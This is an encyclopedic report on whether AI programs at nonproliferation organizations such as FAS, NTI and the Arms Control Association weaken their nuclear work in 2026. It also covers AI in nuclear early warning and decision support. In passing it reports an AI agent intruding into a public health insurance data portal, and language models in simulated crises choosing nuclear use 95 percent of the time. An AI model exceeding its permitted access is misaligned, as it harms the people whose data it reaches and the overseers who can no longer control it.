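# Whether AI programs dilute the nuclear mission of nonproliferation organizations

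## Nonproliferation organizations and the AI work they have taken on

Nonproliferation organizations are think tanks, charities and research centers outside government that were founded to limit the spread, number or use of nuclear weapons. They count warheads, host talks between rival states, train specialists and lobby legislatures. In the past few years the prominent American ones have also begun working on artificial intelligence (AI), because militaries are bringing it into nuclear forces, it helps with their existing work, and many people now regard it as a catastrophic danger of its own. Whether this dilutes the nuclear mission is disputed. The question matters more in 2026 than it would have a decade ago, because the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces has expired and the number of usable warheads is rising.

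### The organizations and what they do

Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in November 1945. FAS now also works on climate, energy and government capacity, but it still runs the Nuclear Information Project, one of the main public sources on the world's arsenals. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine and website from the same period, sets the Doomsday Clock each January and covers nuclear risk, climate change and "disruptive technologies," including AI. It reaches a large audience on a small budget. Its *2024 Annual Report* gives almost seven million views and operating expenses of about $3.7 million, a fifth of which was donated writing and services.

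The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is several times larger. Former senator Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner created it in 2001, and it works on biological as well as nuclear threats. It spent $23.2 million in 2025, about 4 percent of it on a separate AI program, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Meeting the Moment* (2026). The Arms Control Association publishes the magazine *Arms Control Today* and argues for negotiated limits on weapons. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a general foreign-policy institute, so strictly speaking only its Nuclear Policy Program belongs in this company, and even there the line is soft, since one of the program's senior fellows, Ariel Levite, also sits in the technology program. (Carnegie Corporation of New York, which recently renamed itself the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, is a separate body that gives grants to many of these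 groups.)

The most basic service these organizations provide is information. Governments classify most of what they know about nuclear forces, including their own. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda 2025) explains that the FAS project builds its estimates from official documents, testimony, freedom-of-information releases and commercial satellite images. The project publishes its results mainly on the FAS blog, in the Bulletin's "Nuclear Notebook" and in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and it often advises governments and parliamentarians. The work depends on a few people with unusual skills. Hans Kristensen, who directs the project, once noticed a short Chinese state television clip of a military exercise and used it, with satellite images, to find a previously unidentified missile training area of 1,000 square kilometers. According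 to an account from Carnegie Corporation of New York, new types of silo were under construction there, and the Chinese military had covered them with inflatable domes.

In unofficial diplomacy, known as Track 2 talks, scholars and former officials from rival states meet without committing their governments to anything. They can raise ideas that serving officials cannot, and the talks are most useful when official contacts are thin, as they now are between some nuclear-armed states. During 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) ran workshops with Indian, Pakistani and Chinese experts on "fail-safe" reviews, in which a state checks its own safeguards against unauthorized, accidental or mistaken nuclear use. NTI says its earlier lobbying persuaded the US government to carry out such a review between 2022 and 2024, and that its meetings with Chinese experts influenced an arms control paper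 Beijing published in November 2025. Its influence on the Chinese paper is hard to check, since China might have included a passage on accidental launch anyway.

Outside groups have occasionally done practical work as well as discussing policy. In the late 1980s, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, joined the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Soviet Academy of Sciences in a project on verifying deep cuts in nuclear weapons. According to FAS, NRDC installed seismic monitors around Soviet nuclear test sites.

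Much of the rest is lobbying and training. When former Trump administration officials began calling for a return to explosive nuclear testing, NTI organized business, tourism and veterans' groups in Nevada, the only state with the infrastructure for it, and in 2025 the state legislature unanimously passed a resolution opposing such tests. NTI also opened a government relations office that year and has since started a program for senior congressional staff. NTI, the Carnegie Endowment and Harvard's Belfer Center assembled a bipartisan task force of former senior officials, who spent nearly a year on a strategy against proliferation and then briefed senators, NATO and European governments. Outside groups have no authority over weapons through this work, but they are useful to governments because their expertise does not leave with each administration and because their independence makes a warhead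 estimate or a private message more credible to people who would distrust an official one.

### The nuclear situation in late 2026

New START, the 2010 treaty that capped US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving the two countries' strategic competition without limits for the first time since 1972. Morić and Korda warn that both countries could double their deployed warheads within a few years by loading more of them onto existing missiles and bombers. On March 2 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and stop disclosing its size. On May 22 the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most states forgo nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers promise to work toward disarmament, ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Perry World House (2026), a policy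 institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the conference failed even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would still be only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues that since the 1960s the size of China's force has followed its leaders' judgment of who their main adversary is, and disputes the common view in Washington that China is sprinting toward parity.

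SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Of these, about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, 4,012 were on missiles or at bomber bases, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. The world total has kept falling since the Cold War only because Russia and the United States have been dismantling retired warheads, and SIPRI expects that decline to reverse. The usable stockpile has risen every year since 2017, when it reached a low of 9,272, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads, while Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, say about 600. The two figures are not fully independent, because Kristensen and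 Korda also wrote the SIPRI yearbook's chapter on world nuclear forces. Britain now keeps its warhead numbers secret, as France does, and the data exchanges under New START have ended, so the public will depend more heavily on this small group of analysts. Losing even one or two of them to other work would be noticeable.

### Three kinds of AI work

AI activity at these organizations falls into three groups, and the charge of dilution means something different for each.

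AI-nuclear work is research or advocacy on how AI changes the risk that nuclear weapons are used or spread. Much of it concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that the command was adding AI to its nuclear command architecture to "accelerate human decision-making." Carnegie Corporation of New York cites his statement to explain its own concern.

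The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), for example, held a roundtable in Washington on February 10, 2026, for more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) sorts the possible uses of AI in nuclear forces into eight categories, from weapons research and maintenance to early warning, planning and the direction of forces in war. Participants thought the danger varied enormously among these uses. They considered research a lower-risk use and worried most about decision support, meaning software that sorts information or proposes options for human decision-makers. One panelist argued that slowness is valuable in a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk.

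The roundtable also covered second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. States protect it mainly by hiding some of their weapons, for instance on submarines or mobile launchers. If an adversary could use AI to find those weapons, the owner might feel pressure to fire them early in a crisis rather than risk losing them. An analyst who studies this problem is plainly doing nuclear work, so the objection here is narrower than a complaint about abandoning the mission. Critics can object that studying AI in command systems takes time from work on a replacement for New START or on Chinese silos, and that this is a bad choice if AI turns out to matter less to nuclear risk than its prominence suggests. The two kinds of work do compete for analysts' time, though perhaps only slightly. FAS thanked Korda and Eliana Johns for their contributions to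 the roundtable, and both are among the four analysts who produced the July estimate of China's arsenal.

Other work uses AI only as a tool for an existing nuclear task. Morić and Korda propose a way to monitor US and Russian forces now that Russia refuses inspections on its territory. Satellites would count missile silos, submarines in port and bombers on their airfields, and each side would cooperate by, for example, opening silo doors as a satellite passed overhead. For bombers, software would search optical and radar images for aircraft, classify them by type and count them. New START counted each nuclear bomber as carrying one warhead, so under the same rule the bomber count would also give a warhead count. AI does not remove all of the method's limits. For instance, a satellite could count the re-entry vehicles on an open missile but could not tell a real warhead from a decoy, so it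 could only set an upper bound.

Such a project hardly seems a loss to nuclear work. Princeton University's grants for it came from Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation, and it produced a proposal for nuclear arms control. Dilution could still happen if an organization bought expensive software that did the job worse than an experienced analyst, or dismissed the analyst because it had the software, but those would be management failures and have little to do with a change of mission. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI & Tech* page describes more ambitious plans of this sort, including AI agents that would measure nuclear and biological risk in real time. It is unclear how much such measures would add to specialists' judgment.

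Stand-alone AI work addresses AI dangers that have no particular link to nuclear weapons. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) announced a new group of AI safety policy fellows, chosen from 3,700 applicants. They will work on subjects such as how government should evaluate the most advanced AI models, strengthen protections against biological misuse, and build a workforce able to keep AI systems safe. *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (FAS, 2026) attributes the urgency of this work to that year's incidents, including an OpenAI agent's intrusion into the data portal of Australia's public health insurance system.

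The charge of dilution is most plausible for work like this, because nothing the fellows produce will count as nuclear work, but it may still be false. The fellowship belongs to the emerging technology side of FAS, which is separate from the Nuclear Information Project. If the fellowship's money and people would never have come to nuclear policy, the nuclear analysts have lost only some of their leaders' attention. NTI's work on AI and biological weapons also counts as stand-alone AI work under the definition above, but it grew inside NTI's existing biosecurity division, so it is more likely to displace other biosecurity work than nuclear work.

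Programs often mix the three. The remit of FutureSafe, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's AI program, includes both the risks of AI in nuclear weapons modernization and new tools for detecting proliferation, according to *Announcing FutureSafe*. FAS held its February roundtable as part of an 18-month project with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. The project also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, military integration and the governance of advanced AI (Federation of American Scientists 2026). In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 experts to Pacific Grove, California, for a conference on AI in "the nuclear and biological domains," according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026). A budget line or job title with "AI" in it is therefore weak evidence about what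 has happened to nuclear work, and one has to look at the individual project.

Whether money for AI work would otherwise have gone to nuclear work also depends on the donor. The Future of Life Institute, which focuses on AI, paid for the FAS roundtable and might not have paid for a study of missile silos. The Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* project, which will draw up options for reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations, responds to a call from Carnegie Corporation. Carnegie also supports research on verification, so its money was more likely to have gone to other nuclear work.

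### What counts as dilution

In this report, an AI program dilutes an organization's nuclear mission if the organization has less nuclear work or expertise than it would have had without the program. Neither the organization's past nor the nuclear share of its current budget can substitute for this comparison.

Staff counts alone can't show whether an AI program has diluted an organization's nuclear work. Suppose a think tank with ten nuclear analysts hires five people for an AI program, using money that no nuclear project could have won. The nuclear share of its research staff drops from 100 to 67 percent, but no dilution has occurred. Now suppose it hires nobody, but two of the ten analysts start to spend half their time on AI. The staff list doesn't change, but the think tank has lost the equivalent of one full-time nuclear analyst. Finally, suppose nuclear grants shrink and the ten analysts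 become eight while the AI program grows. If the AI grants covered part of the rent and administration, and the think tank would otherwise have fallen to six nuclear analysts, the AI program has saved two nuclear posts. This last case is plausible because nuclear philanthropy has been contracting. The Bulletin told its supporters in its 2024 report that it would have to replace money after a major funder changed priorities.

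Dilution is harder to assess because an organization's nuclear expertise can decline before its output does. If it replaces a retiring satellite imagery specialist with someone who knows AI policy, work already under way may sustain its nuclear publications for a few years. The loss would appear later, perhaps during a crisis or a negotiation, and training a replacement would take time.

No one can observe what an organization would have done without its AI program, so the evidence has to come from less direct questions: what the funder would otherwise have supported, what the program's staff did before, and whether anyone filled the nuclear posts that fell vacant. The three main positions rest on different answers to these questions. Critics of the AI programs hold that they draw money, staff and leaders' attention away from nuclear work just as arms racing returns. Others reply that AI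 is now part of the nuclear danger, so an organization that ignored it would be neglecting its mission. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, writes in its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the two problems "can no longer be understood or governed in isolation." Still others argue that a broader agenda keeps these organizations solvent, and keeps officials and donors listening to them, at a time when nuclear policy alone might not.

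## The case that AI programs weaken nuclear work

The main worry about AI programs is the loss of nuclear expertise. Spencer Gross describes this loss in *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises* (2026). Gross belongs to the young leaders program of Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute in Honolulu, and his article grew out of a July 2025 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. He argues that voters and politicians supported the study of nuclear war during the Cold War because they feared it. That fear has since faded, while a pandemic, the rise of AI and worsening climate disasters have come to feel more immediate. Elected officials now give nuclear issues less time, research money is dwindling, and the universities, think tanks and government offices that employed nuclear specialists are shrinking.

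Gross argues that as governments and foundations shift money toward pandemics, AI and climate, nuclear policy jobs become scarcer, and younger people find it harder to enter the field or stay in it. He warns that the community of experts "may soon be too thin" to deal with new proliferation or the growth of China's arsenal.

His article supports only part of the case against AI programs. He thinks the nuclear field is losing out to AI, but he lists AI as one of three competitors, names no organization, and doesn't say how much money or how many people went to AI. He also thinks part of the remedy is for nuclear specialists to work more closely with AI safety researchers, and he approves of the arms control scholars who stayed relevant in the 1990s by attaching their work to newer concerns.

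### What critics have said about AI in particular

Peter W. Singer, who writes on war and technology, objects to what he sees as a fixation on AI launching nuclear weapons. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an essay for the online publication AI Frontiers, he says scores of academic and think-tank projects study the subject, with millions of dollars from funders that include the Department of Energy, Carnegie Corporation and the Future of Life Institute. One project, at King's College London, made headlines in February 2026 because language models in simulated crises turned to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. Singer thinks no political leader would let AI make the decision to use nuclear weapons, so we learn little about real danger from the scenario. He would rather see grants go to research on arms racing, miscalculation, and fast, maneuverable missiles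 that leave leaders only minutes to respond.

If Singer is right, an organization could keep all its nuclear analysts and still waste a good part of their time. But he is criticizing the choice of questions within AI-nuclear work, and the dangers he prefers to study also involve AI. He doesn't argue that AI programs leave organizations with less nuclear work.

Disarmament campaigners have a different concern. Melissa Parke (2023), who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, called a treaty banning autonomous weapons a necessary first step but said much more was needed. A campaigner could go further and argue that rules about AI in command systems make nuclear weapons look manageable and give governments an easy agreement to sign while they build more of them.

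The strongest version of the charge against the organizations combines these complaints with some guesses about how think tanks work. Few people outside government know warheads, treaties and inspections in detail. AI attracts money and attention, so the think tanks that employ these experts start AI programs. The programs then draw on the people who are hardest to replace, because funders like known names and new teams need experienced managers. Nuclear work declines without any director deciding to cut it, because the senior analysts are busy with AI and have stopped training successors.

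Gross argues that nuclear expertise is eroding, partly because of competition from AI. Blaming the AI programs of particular think tanks is an inference from this argument, and few authors seem to have publicly made that charge against a named organization. The lack of public criticism is only weak evidence that the charge is false, because nuclear specialists have little to gain from criticizing their employer's new program or a foundation they may ask for funding next year. But it does mean that most of the evidence on each mechanism comes from people who were writing about something else.

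### Senior staff time

A small organization can raise money faster than it can produce a senior analyst, so its experienced staff's time often limits its work. AI projects use some of that time even when they have their own staff. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) thanked two nuclear analysts for help with its February roundtable, including Matt Korda, associate director of the Nuclear Information Project. The AI project's leader, Yong-Bee Lim, came from another part of FAS, the Global Risk Program, and FAS also thanked its associate director for AI policy. This suggests that the nuclear analysts advised and others did most of the work, but the acknowledgment doesn't show how much time the advising took.

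Requests for AI work also come from outside these organizations. In *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Jones (2025) calls the nuclear community's expertise "urgently needed" in AI governance. He suggests that nuclear specialists help AI companies refine their voluntary safety policies, invite company staff to workshops and unofficial diplomatic meetings, and advise on the design of new international institutions. Each request is reasonable, but Jones doesn't discuss what the specialists would stop doing to make time for it.

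Some have already answered such calls. The nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda and his colleague James McKeon wrote a guide to the lessons of nuclear verification for people trying to work out how states could check limits on AI. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, presents it as a companion to an essay he had just co-written for *Foreign Affairs* on what is wrong with comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. Panda and McKeon also propose a regular exchange between verification experts in the two fields. A newsletter post that draws on what its writers already know takes little time. A regular exchange would take more, but it would probably involve a few days here and there from people on nuclear salaries, so it might never appear in anyone's AI budget.

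Suppose an organization with ten nuclear analysts wins a grant for two posts in stand-alone AI work. The table compares its nuclear staff with and without the grant to show when such funding dilutes nuclear work.

| How the organization fills the two posts | Nuclear analysts with the grant | Nuclear analysts without it | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires two new people | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reassigns two nuclear analysts | 8 | 10 | 2 |
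| Reassigns two analysts whose nuclear posts it would have cut anyway | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The bottom two rows would look the same on a staff list, and even the director may not have known whether the organization would keep the two nuclear posts. If there was a 50 percent chance that it would have had to cut both anyway, the expected dilution is the loss of one analyst.

The zeros also need some qualification. In the first row, somebody has to supervise the new people. If two senior nuclear analysts each spend one day a week doing so, the organization loses 0.4 of a nuclear post from its most experienced staff. In the last row, the grant does a bit better than break even, because the two reassigned analysts stay at the organization and could help in a nuclear crisis or move back if nuclear money returned. Their nuclear knowledge would become outdated after a while, but a laid-off analyst may leave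 the field altogether.

Headcount also doesn't measure changes in staff quality. An organization could move its two best analysts to AI and replace them with recent graduates, and its nuclear headcount would stay the same. If the grant were for AI-nuclear work, the two analysts would still be doing nuclear work, and only the organization's work on other nuclear subjects would lose them.

### Skills that need practice

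Gross's most specific argument is about treaty verification. The inspections and data exchanges under US-Russian treaties trained generations of inspectors, analysts and diplomats, and he thinks their skills have "no obvious peacetime substitute." Russia suspended its participation in New START three years before the treaty expired, and nobody is now learning the work by doing it. He sees the treaty's end as both a result and a cause of declining expertise, since having fewer experts makes a new agreement harder to reach, and without an agreement there is nowhere to train new ones.

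Much of the relevant knowledge is hard to get from books. Panda and McKeon explain that nuclear verification covers two different jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks inside a country that its civilian program isn't diverting material that could be used in weapons. In arms control, states agree on a protocol for checking each other's compliance. The protocol can be extremely intrusive, as it was under the 1987 treaty that eliminated US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, or it can rely entirely on remote sensors, as the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban does. They warn AI specialists that definitions and mechanics are tedious but critical. Someone who has sat through an argument over what counts as a deployed missile has a sense of where agreements fail that even a clever newcomer will lack.

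The best evidence on how organizations lose such knowledge concerns the people who run and guard the US weapons complex. The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future*, a study funded by the US National Nuclear Security Administration, draws on interviews with 17 specialists and a roundtable with 12. Technical staff there take a long time to become expert, yet a government advisory committee found that median tenure at the laboratories, plants and other sites had fallen from 12 years to eight. The Air Force told the study's author that its promotion system rewards breadth over specialization. As a result, people with nuclear security training move to non-nuclear jobs before teaching their successors, and mid-level sergeants often learn the job alongside the juniors they are supposed to teach.

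A think tank that rewards its best nuclear analysts by putting them in charge of an AI program could produce the same result. The study also found that sponsors of projects at the national laboratories are reluctant to pay for staff who aren't already experts in the subject. This probably applies to think tanks too. A foundation paying for a report on warhead verification will want the established specialist to write it, and if that specialist has moved to AI, there may be no money to train another.

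Still, none of this evidence shows that AI programs caused the loss. Stimson's departing staff gave reasons such as slow career progression, pay and retirement, and a guard force has little in common with a policy institute. The loss that concerns Gross most happened in government. Think tanks never ran treaty inspections, so refusing every AI grant since 2020 would not have helped them keep New START's inspectors in practice. At most, an AI program can speed up the loss by giving the remaining specialists somewhere else to go. It might also slow the loss a little, since a person who helps design checks on AI data centers is still thinking about cheating, intrusiveness and what a suspicious government would accept, though this would preserve general habits of mind better than knowledge of Russian missile bases.

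A critic of AI programs should probably treat nuclear expertise as a kind of insurance. Letting it lapse does almost no harm for years, until a government changes its mind about arms control and wants a workable proposal within months. The value of verification expertise is less clear when no one is negotiating. Panda and McKeon write that the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification have been political, though technology has also limited it. If so, ten more verification specialists would not have saved New START. But Panda and McKeon also tell the AI community to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and that advice applies equally well to nuclear weapons.

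### Recruits

Young people choosing a career can see which field is growing. Critics say AI programs, often in the same building as the nuclear ones, attract people who would otherwise have become nuclear analysts.

Decent anecdotal evidence suggests that nuclear organizations lack young staff. In *The Case for More Fun in the Nuke Field*, Manning (2026) describes what he saw as a fellow at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group. He writes that nonproliferation and disarmament groups "are generally not hiring much" and that teams commonly have only one or two people younger than 27. He says the field has had trouble attracting and keeping young people, especially since the pandemic, and he fears that it could "sleepwalk" into losing a generation of expertise. He focuses on burnout, remote work and loneliness as causes and doesn't mention AI.

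The pull of AI reduces nuclear work only if nuclear organizations have jobs to fill. If a think tank has no entry-level opening, it loses nothing when a graduate goes into AI policy instead. Manning himself says that it is hard to produce dozens of new salaries, which suggests that money for posts is a tighter limit than the supply of applicants. AI programs could do more harm by hiring away staff whom nuclear organizations have already started to train. A 26-year-old with one colleague her own age and no prospect of promotion would be easy to recruit. This is plausible, but establishing how often it happens would take exit interviews or career histories.

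Application numbers don't settle whether AI programs draw people away from nuclear work, either. FAS had 3,700 applicants for its AI safety policy fellowship, while just over 100 people applied for the 26 places in a new training program on AI and nuclear policy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026). But the second program is for mid-career security practitioners, a much smaller group, and its participants come from places such as the US military, civilian agencies and national laboratories. The training could make it easier for nuclear specialists to leave the field for AI work, but the field may also gain technology specialists who learn how nuclear command works.

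### Public and political attention

Critics also fear that AI pushes nuclear weapons off the agenda. A student writing for Politics at NYU in February 2025 complained that there had been three major AI summits in the past five years but no nuclear summit since 2016, and that President Biden's meetings with Xi Jinping had centered on trade and AI governance instead of nuclear arms control. The summits are only loosely comparable, because the 2016 meeting was mainly about keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. The talks with Xi did partly address nuclear weapons, since the two leaders agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch them.

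Singer thinks this agreement was easy because neither man would have considered giving AI that authority. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more positive. It credits concern about AI with creating momentum for international cooperation that has made modest progress on nuclear risks outside traditional arms control. Both could be right. Interest in AI put a small nuclear item on the agenda when larger ones were stuck, which is some evidence against the idea that AI simply replaces nuclear weapons as a topic. Attention to a nuclear problem can also fade without a competing issue. Gross points out that North Korea's arsenal, which took up a great deal of American political effort in the 1990s and early 2000s, now worries few people other than specialists, even though the risk remains.

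The evidence from publications is also ambiguous. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reported a search with the Perplexity chatbot that found several hundred works since 2022 containing both terms. That is a lot of writing on one part of nuclear policy, but a chatbot search gives only a rough count, and without similar counts for topics such as missile defense or treaty verification, one can't tell whether the AI literature displaced anything. Sometimes AI is one topic within an effort to get more nuclear coverage. A grant to the *New York Times* for opinion pieces on nuclear threats lists AI alongside undersea navigation and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The New York Times Company* (2025) justifies the grant partly on the grounds that nuclear coverage can lack volume.

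Psychologists have studied whether one threat crowds out another, though mostly with threats other than nuclear war. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources, so worrying more about one danger makes them worry less about others. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* distinguishes this from a "finite pool of attention," in which people who pay more attention to one threat pay less to the rest. The study treated the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment, using surveys in three countries, Twitter posts and news coverage to track worry and attention. In an early version of the results, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020) found that attention to climate change and terrorism fell as COVID-19 took over, but worry about them did not. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and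 COVID-19* (2021) describes a British survey that questioned 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020. It found little sign that concern about climate change had diminished, and respondents rated climate change a bigger threat than the virus.

If AI affects attention to nuclear weapons as COVID-19 did, people will read and talk less about them without becoming less afraid of them. Nuclear organizations need that attention to get press coverage or meetings with senators, but they can still draw on the public's fear when an event puts nuclear weapons back in the news. The size of the effect is unknown. COVID-19 shut down daily life within weeks, while AI has been a slower and longer distraction.

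In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a common complaint that talk of AI causing human extinction diverts attention from harms it already causes, such as bias and misinformation. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

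The catastrophic headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. This would have supported the distraction hypothesis if it had recurred, but in the third and largest experiment the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance.

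These results make it less likely that concern about one risk simply distracts from another, but they apply only partly to nuclear weapons. Extinction and biased hiring software are both reasons to worry about AI, so a frightening headline about one may well increase concern about the other. Nuclear weapons have no such link unless the headline mentions them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about the importance of other societal issues, which would be more relevant here, but the main article reports no result for that question. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas the public has seen AI news for years. People using a rating scale can also call every issue important without having to choose among them.

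*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, points out that the Hoes and Gilardi experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Crowding out is more likely in institutions because editors, foundation officers and congressional staff have to choose among topics. A committee has only so many hearing days, and a think tank's president can give only so many interviews. The effect still depends on the topic. A hearing on AI in hospitals takes a day that might have gone to nuclear weapons, while a hearing on AI in nuclear early warning may teach senators about missile crews and false alarms when they would never have attended a hearing on New START.

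## The case that AI is now part of the nuclear danger

An organization founded to prevent nuclear war has to study whatever makes nuclear war more likely. If it had counted bombers in 1960 but ignored missiles because they were a different technology, it would have failed at its job by keeping its focus too narrow. Defenders of AI-nuclear work think ignoring AI today would be a similar mistake. They mostly see AI as a risk multiplier that could make old dangers, such as false alarms, surprise attacks and misread intentions, more likely or worse. If they are right, an analyst who understands warheads but not AI will miss part of the problem.

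This argument depends on AI reaching the people and systems involved in nuclear decisions, which has begun to happen in the United States. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission." The command uses them to analyze large streams of data, but that could include anything from missile warning to office paperwork, so it is unclear how close AI is to decisions about nuclear use.

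Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 senior experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) about how AI combines with cheap satellites, smartphones, drones and commercial data. Their study, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, reports a range of opinions instead of a consensus. Interviews like these are good for finding out what could go wrong but can't show how likely it is. The study was also the first product of FutureSafe, NTI's new AI program, so NTI had some interest in finding a need for the program.

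### Early warning

Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch and radars track the missile, but people have to judge whether the warning is real. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could help them. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect unusual readings from a failing sensor. Detecting these failures could be valuable because technical faults caused several past nuclear false alarms. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks.

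A detected missile launch may be a test rather than an attack, and Agahi points out that AI may lack the political and military context needed to tell which. Training is also a problem because nobody has fought a large nuclear war. Developers would have to use synthetic data, meaning simulated records of attacks.

Shaw and colleagues suggest having several different models vote on each warning. This works well if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each raise a false alarm for 1 percent of harmless events. If their errors are independent, at least two will raise a false alarm for the same event only about 0.03 percent of the time. But if all three were trained on the same simulated attacks, the same harmless events may trigger false alarms in all of them, and the vote's false-alarm rate could stay close to 1 percent.

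By making false alarms rarer, AI could also make each one more dangerous, because operators might be more likely to believe it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite report of incoming American missiles, partly because he distrusted the new system. If AI eliminated nine out of ten false alarms but operators became 20 times as likely to believe each remaining one, the risk of acting on a false alarm would double. These numbers are invented, and trust might rise much less, but a warning system's safety depends on its operators as well as its accuracy.

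### Decision support and time

Decision-support software could influence a nuclear decision even if no machine has the authority to launch. It might summarize the intelligence, estimate what the enemy intends and propose responses, and it could leave out the best option before a president chooses. In his September editorial for the Arms Control Association, Daryl Kimball warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of options, generated by algorithms, that omit more creative solutions. He also worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment.

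An expert NTI interviewed described how this might happen without the president noticing. A language model can instantly produce a detailed, polished briefing, and a president may assume that subordinates put a lot of thought into it. The president may also never have practiced making a nuclear decision. Keeping a human in the loop would not help much, because the human would be making what the study calls "good decisions based on bad information."

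Agahi sees a warning in the US-Israeli war on Iran, in which the American military used AI to analyze intelligence and identify targets. A strike on an elementary school in Minab on February 28 killed more than 150 people. How much AI contributed is disputed, so the strike is weak evidence about automation bias, but it shows how badly fast targeting can go wrong when nobody adequately checks the intelligence.

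AI might instead improve decisions. Shaw and colleagues suggest that language models could explore many ways out of a crisis and find a compromise that tired officials had missed. They also want governments to modernize crisis communication channels as urgently as they modernize weapons. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp return to their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. Human staff can also give a president a bad list of options, so AI advice should be compared with ordinary briefings.

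AI could also lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide. Singer says nuclear command systems have traditionally given leaders about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and weigh a response. If analysts need five minutes to check a warning and software needs one, the president gains four minutes to think. But a military might use the time to act sooner, especially if it believed its adversary was doing the same. Kimball proposes moving away from postures that call for prompt retaliation, which would reduce the pressure to act quickly whether or not AI was involved.

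Singer is more worried about boost-glide missiles, which he says use AI-enabled controls to maneuver around sensors and could cut the decision window to less than ten minutes. AI's share of this danger may be modest. Engineers built maneuvering warheads decades before current AI, and infrared satellites can still detect the rocket that launches a glider. The defender mainly loses time for radar confirmation and some ability to predict the target.

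### Finding hidden forces

AI could weaken second-strike capability by making mobile missiles and submarines easier to find. It could search satellite images, radio signals and other data faster than human analysts, and combine clues that mean little separately.

Small improvements in tracking could greatly increase an attacker's chance of destroying all of a state's mobile launchers. If a state had 100 launchers and an attacker could find and destroy each one with 90 percent probability, ten would survive on average. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 1 in 38,000. At 99 percent, one would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 37 percent. Real outcomes would not be independent, since one good decoy or a spell of bad weather could save many launchers. An attacker would also have to trust a tracking system that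 it had never tested in a nuclear war.

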